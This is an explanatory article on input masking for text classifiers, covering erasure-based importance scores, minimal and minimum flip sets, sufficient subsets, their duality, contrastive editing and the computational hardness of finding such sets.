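# Input masking in text classification: finding the fewest words whose removal changes the output, and using masks to explain and train models

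## Text classifiers, masks and the effect of erasing one piece of the input

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and ordinary mail, or accident reports by type of injury. The most accurate programs for this are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a category without giving a reason. Input masking examines such a program from outside by removing words from a text, running the program again and comparing the two outputs. If the category changes, the original output depended on the missing words, and the fewer words removed, the more specific the finding. Researchers also use masking to train models, by feeding them texts with gaps or by training a model to select the words that a classifier may use.

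### From words to a label

A text classifier is a model that scores every possible label for a text and outputs the label with the highest score. A neural network first has to convert the words into numbers, and *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes the usual method. Each word starts as a one-hot vector, a long list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary. The model replaces this vector with an embedding, a much shorter list of learned numbers, and its later layers combine the embeddings into a representation of the whole text.

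The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The classifiers in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), which are versions of the pretrained language network BERT, all work this way. A general-purpose language model can also classify text when given a written instruction. In one prompt from *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), the model Gemma 4 31B receives a review excerpt with a proposed sentiment label and is told to answer only "True" or "False". The probability of "True" can then serve as the score for that label.

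A mask is a list with a 1 for each word that stays and a 0 for each word that is removed. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and therefore 2⁶ = 64 possible masks. The mask 1 1 0 1 1 1 removes "never", which in this example turns the sentiment score from positive to negative. *SPEX* replaces the removed word with a special mask token. Other methods close the gap or insert a vector of zeros, and the choice can affect the result.

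Covert and Lundberg (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat explanations of this type as one family, whose members differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise each feature's influence. For a classifier, the main choice is whether to measure the score or the label. In a two-label task, a large fall in the probability of "positive", from 0.99 to 0.60, leaves the label unchanged, while a small fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it to "negative". With five labels, the top label may have only a third of the probability, and a slight shift can be enough for another label to overtake it.

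Two common measures use the score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, apply them to a rationale, meaning the words selected from a text as the evidence for a decision:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted label after removal of the rationale. Higher is better.
- The sufficiency score is the fall in that probability when only the rationale remains. Lower is better.

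Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 when the selected words are removed, and to 0.85 when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05, both good scores. Real scores are often less impressive. DeYoung and colleagues used the benchmark's film reviews to test LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. Averaged over selections of between 1 and 50 per cent of the words, LIME's selections scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for words picked at random. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after words are removed.

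### Representation erasure

The simplest mask removes a single item. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, made this into a general method. They erased single dimensions of the word vectors, hidden units (the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output) and whole words. They erased a dimension by setting its value to zero, then ran the already trained model on the altered input.

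Their measure starts from the model's loss on a text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The importance of an item is the relative change in loss:

importance = (loss after erasure − loss before erasure) / loss before erasure

averaged over the examples. Li and colleagues printed the two losses in the opposite order, which would make harmful erasures negative and cap every score at 1. Their tables list harmful erasures as positive, with values as high as 104, so the order given here is the one that fits their results.

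If erasing one word from a review lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.105 to 2.303, and the word's importance is (2.303 − 0.105) / 0.105, or about 21. The division is a problem for texts that the model already classifies with near certainty, because their original loss is tiny and dividing by it gives a huge score.

| Probability of correct label before | After | Loss before | Loss after | Importance |
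|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 2.303 | 228 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 4.1 |

The first three rows end at the same probability, but their scores differ by a factor of almost a hundred. In the last row, a drop of four percentage points that leaves the text safely in its original category scores higher than the drop of forty points in the first row. The scale is also asymmetric. Because a loss cannot fall below zero, an erasure that helps the model can score no lower than −1, while one that hurts it has no upper limit.

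Later work has mostly kept the procedure but dropped the division. The resulting measure, called leave-one-out importance, is the change in the model's score or loss when one word is removed. *AISA* (2026), a system for highway construction safety, applies it to written narratives by subtracting the probability without the word from the probability with it. On that scale, the second row of the table scores 0.80 and the last row 0.04, which seems a much more sensible ordering.

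A second difference is that *AISA* tracks the label the model predicted, whereas Li and colleagues track the correct label. These are the same when the model is right. When it is wrong, a word that supports the prediction harms the model's accuracy, so the same erasure can be positive on one measure and negative on the other. Tracking the predicted label explains an output, while tracking the correct label is better suited to finding the causes of mistakes, which is how Li and colleagues use it.

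### Dimensions and hidden units

Li and colleagues first studied individual dimensions of word vectors rather than whole words. They took 50-dimensional vectors from two standard collections, word2vec and GloVe, and trained small networks on eight tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, recognising names, identifying prefixes and predicting how frequent a word is. With the GloVe vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant instead. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both.

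Retraining without the two dimensions had little effect on most tasks. Accuracy rose from 0.912 to 0.914 on part-of-speech tagging, from 0.954 to 0.959 on names and from 0.334 to 0.339 on prefixes. Recognition of word shape (here, the number of characters) fell from 0.256 to 0.250. The only clear loss was in predicting word frequency, where the error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. This is consistent with the two dimensions seeming to encode word frequency. The size of a word's value in dimension 31 accounts for 55 per cent of the variance in frequency, and the size of its value in dimension 26 accounts for 27 per cent. Word2vec has no such dimensions, presumably because its training procedure skips many occurrences of common words.

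An importance score therefore describes a particular trained network. Networks that had learned to use dimension 31 relied on it heavily, but others did just as well without it because the same information was available elsewhere in the vector. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step, made importance more even. When Li and colleagues erased hidden units in the part-of-speech tagger, the scores were also generally lower and more uniform in the higher layers. Li and colleagues concluded that the final decision is less sensitive to any single unit in those layers.

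Researchers have since found something similar in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *BERT Busters* (2021) isolated a few "outlier" dimensions, involving less than 0.0001 per cent of a model's parameters, whose removal badly disrupts the model. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues disabled two of them in BERT. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent, while disabling two random dimensions changed nothing. The values in these dimensions again track word frequency. The damage again depends on timing, since Puccetti and colleagues note that a model recovers fully if the dimensions are removed before it is trained on the task.

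Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) set the outlier dimensions of the last layer to zero in eight more recent language models (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*). Next-word accuracy dropped from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12b, but only from 42.7 to 42.5 per cent in OPT-13b. In most of the models, these dimensions push the output towards common words such as "the".

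### Words in film reviews

For whole words, Li and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. People had labelled every sentence, and every phrase within it, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Li and colleagues compared three networks that process a sentence word by word. The plain recurrent network (RNN) carries a running summary forward from each word to the next. The LSTM adds gates that control what the summary keeps and discards, and the Bi-LSTM runs in both directions. On whole sentences, the RNN was 45.3 per cent accurate, the LSTM 50.1 per cent and the Bi-LSTM 52.6 per cent, which was a record at the time.

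All three gave their highest importance scores to words that plainly express an opinion. "Masterpiece" came first for the Bi-LSTM with 104 and for the LSTM with 32, and "pathetic" came first for the RNN with 8.3. The scores for some common opinion words show the general pattern and its exceptions:

| Word | Bi-LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
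| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the Bi-LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words and the RNN the least, and they attribute the difference to the gates. The order holds for eight of the ten words they list. However, the formula could produce part of the gap. A more accurate model tends to have smaller losses on the texts it classifies correctly, and smaller losses inflate the scores, so a Bi-LSTM that was merely more confident would also appear more sensitive.

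The negative scores are more useful, to my mind the best part of the experiment would be lost without them.

 They mark words whose removal improves the prediction, and so point to what led the model astray. The lowest score for the Bi-LSTM, −0.90, belongs to "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label. A score of −0.90 means that nine tenths of the loss disappeared, as it would if the probability of the correct label rose from 0.10 to 0.79. From lists of such words Li and colleagues drew four patterns of error:

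1. An opinion word describes the film's content and expresses no judgement of the film, as when a story "evokes shame" in a review that is favourable.
2. The context reverses the word's usual sense. "Bonehead" is normally an insult, and "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is high praise.
3. The word stands in an unreal or ironic statement, such as "i should be enjoying this".
4. The word belongs to the half of a sentence that the other half outweighs. "Revelatory" is one case, and "pleasing" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" is another.

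One entry in the RNN's list that doesn't fit is the one-word review "brimful", which is labelled neutral and has a score of −0.86. Erasing the word leaves only a full stop, and the model does better on that than on the original review. The score therefore reflects the network's output on an input without words more than how it handles "brimful".

*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) independently supports the broader finding. It ranked words by a different method, which passes the output score back through the network's layers to give each word a share. Deleting the words with the lowest shares raised accuracy on documents that the classifier had got wrong.

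Accuracy on the treebank's five-label task has risen only moderately since. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, list 55.5 per cent for a large BERT model, and a classifier in *Training with ML-labeled Data via Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reached 58.3 per cent after training on 128 examples per label. The easier task of telling positive from negative is close to solved. Gosai, De and colleagues (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, report 97 to 98 per cent for large language models on standard benchmarks, but still list sarcasm and negation as open problems. The fourth pattern also still occurs in at least one documented case. A language model in *ZeroTuning* (2025) labelled a favourable treebank sentence negative because the sentence opens with "hardly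 a masterpiece, but".

### What single erasures miss

Removing one word rarely changes a label. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that deleting a single token (a word or piece of a word) lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points on three datasets, including the sentiment treebank. A low leave-one-out score is therefore normal, and it can mean either that the word is irrelevant or that another word provides the same information.

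Testing one value at a time can make important values seem irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which stays true when either 1 is hidden. Testing each value separately leads to the conclusion that neither matters, even though together they determine the result. The same can happen with a review that calls a film both "wonderful" and "brilliant". If either word is enough to keep the label positive, both get a score near zero, and the label changes only when both are removed.

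Words can also combine to mean something that neither means alone. Kang and colleagues point out that in "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" a positive score each and miss the double negative that makes the sentence favourable. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call such combinations synergistic when the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, and redundant when it falls short. Their method accounts for both, and the words and other inputs it selects influence model output over 20 per cent more than those chosen by scoring each input separately.

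Testing combinations of words takes a lot of computation, because a text of 120 words allows only 120 single erasures but more than 10³⁶ different masks. For the last part of their work, Li and colleagues therefore stopped scoring words one at a time and looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label.

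## What counts as a minimal set of decision-changing words

A set of words whose removal changes the label can be called "smallest" in two senses. It can be smallest because removing only some of its words would not change the label, or because no set with fewer words would change it. The same set often meets both definitions, and researchers tend to use "minimal" for both, but the two definitions can lead to different explanations of the same decision.

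### Two definitions

Both definitions start from a flip set, which is a set of words in a text whose joint removal makes the classifier output a different label. The earlier one comes from Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, two years before Li and colleagues. They wanted advertisers and website owners to be able to find out why a classifier had marked a particular web page as adult content. For a document D that the classifier C puts in class c, a set of words E is an explanation if it meets three conditions:

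1. Every word in E occurs in D.
2. C(D \ E) ≠ c, where D \ E is the document without the words in E.
3. No proper subset E′ of E has C(D \ E′) ≠ c.

Conditions 1 and 2 describe a flip set, and condition 3 makes it a minimal flip set. Li and colleagues pose an optimisation problem instead. In the same notation, they look for the set E that solves

minimise |E| subject to C(D \ E) ≠ c

where |E| is the number of words removed. The solution is a minimum flip set, meaning one with the fewest words of all flip sets for that text. Li and colleagues introduce the formula as a search for "a minimal subset", but the formula demands more than that.

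A toy classifier makes the difference easier to see. Suppose it gives a film review 3 points for the word "great", 1 for "good" and 1 for "fun", subtracts 1.5, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. A review with all three words has eight possible masks:

| Removed | Kept | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | great, good, fun | 3.5 | positive |
| great | good, fun | 0.5 | positive |
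| good | great, fun | 2.5 | positive |
| fun | great, good | 2.5 | positive |
| good, fun | great | 1.5 | positive |
| great, good | fun | −0.5 | negative |
| great, fun | good | −0.5 | negative |
| all three | nothing | −1.5 | negative |

No single deletion changes the label. Removing "great" together with either of the other words does, so {great, good} and {great, fun} are minimal flip sets. The set of all three words is also a flip set, but it isn't minimal because it contains smaller flip sets. Both minimal sets are also minimum, because no flip set has fewer than two words.

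A minimum flip set is always minimal, since a proper subset that also changed the label would be a flip set with fewer words. But a minimal flip set may not be minimum. If "great" is worth only 2 points and the classifier subtracts 2.5, the full review now scores 1.5. Removing "great" lowers the score to −0.5, as does removing both "good" and "fun", but removing only one of those two leaves it at 0.5. The sets {great} and {good, fun} are therefore both minimal, but only {great} is minimum.

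The same happens with real pages. In one of Martens and Provost's examples, a linear classifier stops treating a page as adult content once the words "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" are removed. Keeping "nude" but removing the six words "searches", "domain", "adult", "men", "lesbian" and "and" also changes the decision. This second removal leaves the score only 0.0002 below the threshold, so restoring almost any word that had counted towards the class would reverse the change. The longer set is arguably more useful, because only it shows that the classifier treats "lesbian" as a sign of adult content.

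Martens and Provost list finding one "minimum-sized" explanation and finding all minimal explanations as separate goals a user might have, along with more modest goals such as finding a few explanations quickly.

The two definitions also count words differently. Martens and Provost represent a document by how often each word occurs in it, so removing a word means removing every occurrence. Li and colleagues decide separately whether to remove the word at each position. If a review's classification changes only when all three occurrences of "great" are removed, the flip set has size one under Martens and Provost's definition and size three under Li and colleagues'. Martens and Provost's method also cannot remove the "not" in "not bad" while keeping another "not" elsewhere in the text.

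### Flip sets and the words that are enough

The table also shows which words are enough to keep the review positive when all the others are removed. "Great" is enough by itself. "Good" and "fun" are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore {great} and {good, fun}.

Each of these sufficient subsets shares at least one word with each of the flip sets, {great, good} and {great, fun}. Mathematicians call a set that shares an element with every set in a collection a hitting set of that collection, and they call it minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. The two flip sets have only two minimal hitting sets, {great}, because "great" is in both, and {good, fun}, which takes the other word from each. These are the two sufficient subsets. The relation also holds in reverse, because the minimal hitting sets of {great} and {good,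 fun} are the two flip sets.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that this relation is general, building on a 1980s result about diagnosing faulty systems. It calls a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction an abductive explanation, which answers "why this label?". A minimal set whose alteration can change the prediction is a contrastive explanation, which answers "why not another label?". The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of all the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so a complete list of either kind is enough to work out the other. Even without a complete list, a word that flips the label by itself must belong to every abductive explanation. In the reweighted version of the example, "great" is such a word, and the abductive explanations are {great, good} and {great, fun}.

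The word "guarantees" matters here. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, spell out the two definitions:

- A set X is sufficient for the prediction if *every* input that agrees with the original on X gets the same label. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind.
- A set Y is sufficient for changing the prediction if *some* input that differs from the original only within Y gets another label. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind.

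When the only permitted change is to delete words, an abductive explanation must preserve the label no matter which of the other words are deleted, or how many. The proof depends on this requirement. If the kept words share nothing with some flip set, deleting that flip set leaves the kept words in place but changes the label. If the kept words include at least one word from every flip set, the remaining words can't contain a whole flip set, so deleting any of them preserves the label.

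A sufficient subset only has to pass one of these tests, the one that removes all the other words at once. This makes no difference in the three-word review, because every word counts towards "positive". If removing all the other words doesn't change the label, removing only some of them won't either.

Negation alone can break the agreement. For example, a review contains the words "not", "bad" and "fun", and a classifier scores "bad" as −3, "fun" as 1 and "not" as 0. The classifier adds 4 when "not" and "bad" are both present, then subtracts 0.5 from the total.

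| Removed | Kept | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | not, bad, fun | 1.5 | positive |
| not | bad, fun | −2.5 | negative |
| bad | not, fun | 0.5 | positive |
| fun | not, bad | 0.5 | positive |
| not, bad | fun | 0.5 | positive |
| not, fun | bad | −3.5 | negative |
| bad, fun | not | −0.5 | negative |
| all three | nothing | −0.5 | negative |

The minimal flip sets are {not} and {bad, fun}, and their minimal hitting sets are {not, bad} and {not, fun}. Keeping either hitting set preserves the label whatever happens to the third word. But {fun} is also a sufficient subset, because "fun" alone scores 0.5, and it shares no word with the flip set {not}. Deleting "not" makes the review negative even when "fun" remains. The duality therefore holds for abductive explanations but can fail for sufficient subsets.

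### Backward selection

The best-known method for finding such subsets uses the single test. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, define a "sufficient input subset" as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's score at or above a chosen threshold when a mask hides all the others. For the mask they use the average value of each feature. To avoid trying every subset, they work backwards from the full text:

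1. Try removing each remaining word in turn, and discard the one whose loss leaves the score highest. Continue until no words are left, noting the order.
2. Start from an empty text and restore the words in reverse order, beginning with the last one discarded, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored words form a sufficient input subset.
3. Take those words out of the original text and repeat the procedure on what remains. Stop when the remaining words no longer reach the threshold.

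In the "great, good, fun" review, removing "good" or "fun" leaves a score of 2.5, while removing "great" leaves 0.5, so one of the two weaker words is removed first. The other is removed next, and "great" is removed last. Adding "great" back gives 1.5, which is above zero, so the first subset is {great}. The remaining words, "good" and "fun", score 0.5 together but −0.5 each on their own, so the second subset is {good, fun}, which leaves no words.

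Step 1 discards every word, even though the score might drop below the threshold much earlier, because the score can recover. In the negation example, it falls to −2.5 when "not" is removed and returns to 0.5 when "bad" is removed next. A search that stopped at the first drop below the threshold could miss a smaller subset later on.

Step 3 ensures that no word appears in more than one subset. Carter and colleagues want this because it limits the number of subsets and makes each one a separate piece of evidence. They found three in a beer review that their network rated positive for aroma. However, the method misses any subset that overlaps one it has already found. With the reweighted classifier, the sufficient subsets are {great, good} and {great, fun}. After the method finds one of them and removes its words, including "great", the only one-point word left cannot reach the threshold.

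The subsets it does find together form a flip set, because the procedure stops only when the text without them no longer gets its original label. This flip set may not be minimal. In the original example, it contains all three words, although two would be enough.

Carter and colleagues prefer sufficient subsets to flip sets partly because a sufficient subset can be interpreted without the rest of the text, whereas the effect of removing a flip set depends on the words that remain. The {fun} subset in the negation example shows the drawback of ignoring the other words. "Fun" would be enough to produce the label in an otherwise empty review, but in the actual review the label depends on "not". A sufficient subset can therefore show what supports a decision, but finding what could overturn it requires flip sets.

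### Hard cases

**Redundant evidence.** In *Double Trouble*, a BERT classifier labels the film review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." as positive. Deleting any single word, even "entertaining", leaves the label positive with a confidence of 1.0.

The flip-set definition still applies here, and any flip set for the sentence has at least two words. Either "enormously" or "entertaining" may be enough to keep the label positive when the other is removed, but the classifier may also label almost any fragment of this sort positive.

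**Removals that undo a flip.** In the negation example, {not} is a flip set, but {not, bad} isn't. Adding a word to a flip set can therefore stop it from flipping the label, which makes large removals hard to interpret. If deleting ten words leaves the label unchanged, deleting just one of them might still have changed it.

It also makes minimality harder to check. One test is to put the removed words back one at a time and see whether the original label returns each time. Martens and Provost use this test when they restate their definition in terms of masks, and Carter and colleagues prove a similar one-word-at-a-time property for their subsets. The test is enough for a linear classifier. With other classifiers, removing three words might change the label, removing any two of them might not, and removing a particular one of them might. The three-word set would then pass the test but break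 condition 3. Martens and Provost therefore added a step that also tries putting back combinations of words, though they never saw a case that needed it in their experiments.

Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of a contrastive explanation avoids the first difficulty because it requires only that some change within the set alters the label. Any set that includes "not", such as {not, bad}, is then sufficient to change the prediction, because one can delete "not" and keep the other words. The minimal sets are the same under both definitions, so the duality holds even for classifiers that handle negation.

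A text can have more than one minimum flip set. The three-word review has two, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. In Martens and Provost's experiment with web pages, the search found an average of 12 explanations per page that tied for smallest with a linear classifier, and 18 with a nonlinear one. The true numbers may be higher, because the search stopped expanding once it had at least ten explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues also found many explanations per record outside text, with an average of 67 contrastive and 59 abductive explanations on one dataset of 1,000 records.

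A program that reports a single minimum flip set has therefore often made an arbitrary choice. The words it leaves out may matter as much as those it includes. For example, the set {great, good} leaves out "fun", which has the same weight as "good".

Some pages have no short set of words whose removal changes the classification. Martens and Provost allowed up to 30 words per explanation, and their method found one for 84 per cent of pages with the linear classifier. The remaining pages had too much evidence, either many words that each pointed weakly to adult content or many that pointed to it strongly. One of the three pages whose scores they plotted needed about 40 words removed. Another page, with 180 distinct words, needed 35 removed, including "if", "are" and "these". That list is short compared with the classifier's vocabulary of 73,730 words, but it contains about a fifth of the page's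 distinct words and does little to show which ones mattered most.

For pages that the linear classifier marked as adult content, the smallest explanations averaged 15.3 words when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. Its mistakes tended to rest on less evidence, which makes them easier to explain.

Some documents have no flip set. A review containing only the word "fun" scores −0.5 with the original toy classifier, so it is classified as negative. Deleting "fun" lowers the score to −1.5. The review is negative because it has too little praise, and deleting words cannot add any. For this reason, Martens and Provost limit their definition to classes other than the default, which is the class a document gets when there is no evidence for any other.

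Some default decisions do have flip sets. A page may contain evidence for another class that other words outweigh, and removing those words changes the decision. The linear classifier missed 46 adult pages in the test data, and Martens and Provost found a flip set for every one. Removing "watch" and "bikini" from one page made the classifier label it as adult content, presumably because it had learned to associate swimwear with ordinary pages.

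A flip set must exist if the classifier gives an empty text a different label from the one under study. In that case, the set of all the text's words is a flip set, and it must contain a minimal one. If the labels are the same, there may be no flip set. This applies to neural networks too, because they still output some label for a blank input even though nobody chooses a default class for them. Similarly, Carter and colleagues' method returns nothing when a fully masked input already reaches the threshold, because no particular words are needed to reach it.

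When a classifier has more than two labels, both founding definitions accept any change of label. Li and colleagues applied theirs to hotel reviews rated from 1 to 5, where a fall from 5 to 4 counts as much as a fall from 5 to 1. The smallest set of words whose removal changes the rating may therefore explain only why the model predicted, for example, 5 rather than 4.

An example in *Double Trouble* shows how much the choice of alternative can matter. The classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar" and "Two women are at a bar", it correctly answers that the second follows from the first. Of the 18 possible single deletions, counting full stops, only deleting "women" from the first sentence changes the answer, to "neutral". Deleting "bar" from the second sentence lowers the confidence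 to 0.54 but does not change the label. So {women} is a minimum flip set, but it does not explain why the answer was not "contradiction".

One can instead require a change to a named label, but Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the duality then no longer applies. In this example, keeping at least one word from every set leading to "contradiction" rules out only that label. The answer could still change to "neutral", so those words do not guarantee the original answer.

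### Adversarial examples

Researchers who attack classifiers also look for small changes that alter the output. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would barely notice, or would at least give the same answer, but the model gives a different one. Li and colleagues acknowledge the similarity in a footnote and name two differences.

They say that adversarial methods change the continuous numbers inside word vectors, whereas their own method removes whole words. That was a reasonable description in 2016, but it no longer separates the two fields. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) cites several attacks that replace words. Huang and Marques-Silva define an adversarial example as any input within a chosen distance of the original that gets a different label. One of their distances is the number of features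 changed, so deleting any flip set within the size limit produces an adversarial example. They also prove that the features that differ in an adversarial example always include a contrastive explanation.

Li and colleagues also draw a distinction based on purpose, arguing that adversarial examples reveal flaws in a model and are usually unsuited to explaining how it reaches a decision. Ross and colleagues draw the distinction more sharply, defining an adversarial example as one that changes the model's output while the correct label stays the same. A contrastive explanation doesn't require the correct label to stay the same.

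This distinction is better, but it does not put all flip sets in one category. Deleting "not" from "not bad" changes what the review means, so the classifier should change its output. Deleting "great" and "good" from the three-word review leaves "fun", which most people would still call positive, but the classifier labels it negative. That deletion is both an explanation and an adversarial example, because it shows which words the classifier needed for its decision and that it needs more words than a person would.

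Carter and colleagues object to flip sets for this reason, saying that such sets "can produce adversarial artifacts that are hard to interpret". The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own method. A sufficient subset is often a handful of words in an otherwise masked text, which is usually further from ordinary writing than a text with a few words missing.

### Replacing words instead of removing them

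MiCE, a system by Ross and colleagues, explains a classifier's decision by editing the text until the classifier outputs a chosen label. It masks some of the words, has a language model fill the gaps, and repeats this with different amounts of masking. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues chose the label that the classifier had ranked second. They measured the size of an edit as the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into the edited one, divided by the length of the original. On a set of film reviews, MiCE reached the chosen label every time, with an average edit size of 17 per cent.

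Unlike a deletion, a substitution adds new evidence. Suppose the toy classifier also gives −3 for "awful". Replacing "great" with "awful" lowers the score of the three-word review from 3.5 to −2.5, and replacing "good" or "fun" lowers it to −0.5. Any single substitution therefore changes the label, whereas deletion required removing "great" and one other word. If such replacements are allowed, each word is a contrastive explanation by itself, and only all three together guarantee the label. These results depend more on the strength of "awful" than on the words in the review.

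Substitution can change the output when deletion cannot. The review that contained only "fun" had no flip set, but replacing "fun" with "great" raises its score to 1.5, which makes it positive. Substitution can also test a different hypothesis about the same word. In one film review full of praise, MiCE changed the rating at the end from "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. This showed that a low rating could override everything else in the review, whereas deleting the rating would have tested whether the classifier needed it.

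"Minimal" has a looser meaning in MiCE's name than in either of the founding definitions. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may contain unnecessary parts, because searching for edits without any would take too much computation. The edits are also not unique. On 76 reviews that people had also rewritten to reverse the sentiment, the human edits averaged 15 per cent in size and MiCE's averaged 18 per cent, but MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the original words that people changed.

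## Finding the set by direct search

The simplest way to find a minimum flip set is to remove each word in turn, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on, stopping as soon as the label changes. This always finds the smallest set if there is one, but the number of groups to test grows too fast. A 120-word review has 7,140 pairs, 280,840 groups of three and 190,578,024 groups of five. At a thousandth of a second per text, a classifier would need more than two days to test all the groups of five.

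*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports such a search on a model that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. Here films take the place of words. For someone who had watched 34 films, the search took almost two hours to find six whose removal changed the prediction. For someone with 151 films, it ran out of memory after checking the groups of four. Faster methods check only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so they may miss the smallest one that changes the prediction.

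### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists call a problem polynomial if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. The hardest of these are NP-complete. A polynomial method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe none exists.

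*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared two problems for models with binary input features. The "minimum change" problem is to decide whether changing at most *k* features can change the output. The "minimum sufficient reason" problem is to decide whether *k* or fewer features can guarantee the output whatever values the others take. This amounts to searching for the smallest abductive explanation.

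| | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A perceptron adds up the weights of the features that are on and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network with at least one layer of units between input and output. The class Σ₂ᵖ includes problems that researchers believe are harder than any in NP. The rows differ in difficulty because a sufficient reason is harder to check than a proposed change. Running the network once shows whether a proposed change alters the output, but confirming a sufficient reason requires showing that no combination of values for the other features would alter it.

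In Barceló and colleagues' version of minimum change, features can switch on as well as off. Deleting words only switches features off, but a small adjustment to their proof shows that this restriction doesn't make the problem easier. They start from vertex cover, an NP-complete problem that asks for the fewest points that touch every line in a diagram of points joined by lines. They turn the diagram into a neural network whose features all start off, so the only possible changes switch features on. Swapping the meanings of "on" and "off" turns those changes into deletions.

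The swapped version could be a spam filter that flags any message containing both words of a listed pair. Suppose the pairs are "free" and "prize", "prize" and "claim", and "claim" and "now". Getting "claim free prize now" past the filter requires removing at least one word from each pair. This takes at least two words, and "prize" and "claim" are enough. The words correspond to the points in vertex cover and the pairs to the lines, so a fast way to find the minimum flip set for every such filter would also be a fast way to solve vertex cover. The filter needs only one hidden layer, with a unit for each pair that outputs 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise.

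Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that even approximating the smallest set is hard. They treat sufficient and contrastive explanations, for single inputs and for whole datasets, as versions of the task of finding the smallest set of features for which some measure reaches a threshold. For a single input to a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the minimum size, such as twice the minimum, unless P = NP. This holds even when the changed features take their values from a single reference input. If that reference is a blank text, the changes are deletions.

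A contrived classifier shows why. Its text contains words that encode a puzzle, followed by many filler words. Deleting the right combination of puzzle words solves the puzzle. The label changes only if the deletions solve the puzzle or remove the whole text. If the puzzle has a solution, some flip set is no larger than the number of puzzle words; otherwise, the only flip set is the entire text. With enough filler, even a very rough estimate of the minimum size would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution, and deciding that can be NP-complete. Finding any minimal flip set would also reveal it, because the whole text is minimal only when the puzzle has no solution.

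For a whole dataset, Bassan and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, a simple greedy method finds a contrastive explanation whose size is within some factor of the minimum, and that this factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Averaging over inputs ensures that adding a feature to the set never lowers the measure. For a single text, adding a feature can lower it, because removing an extra word can undo a flip.

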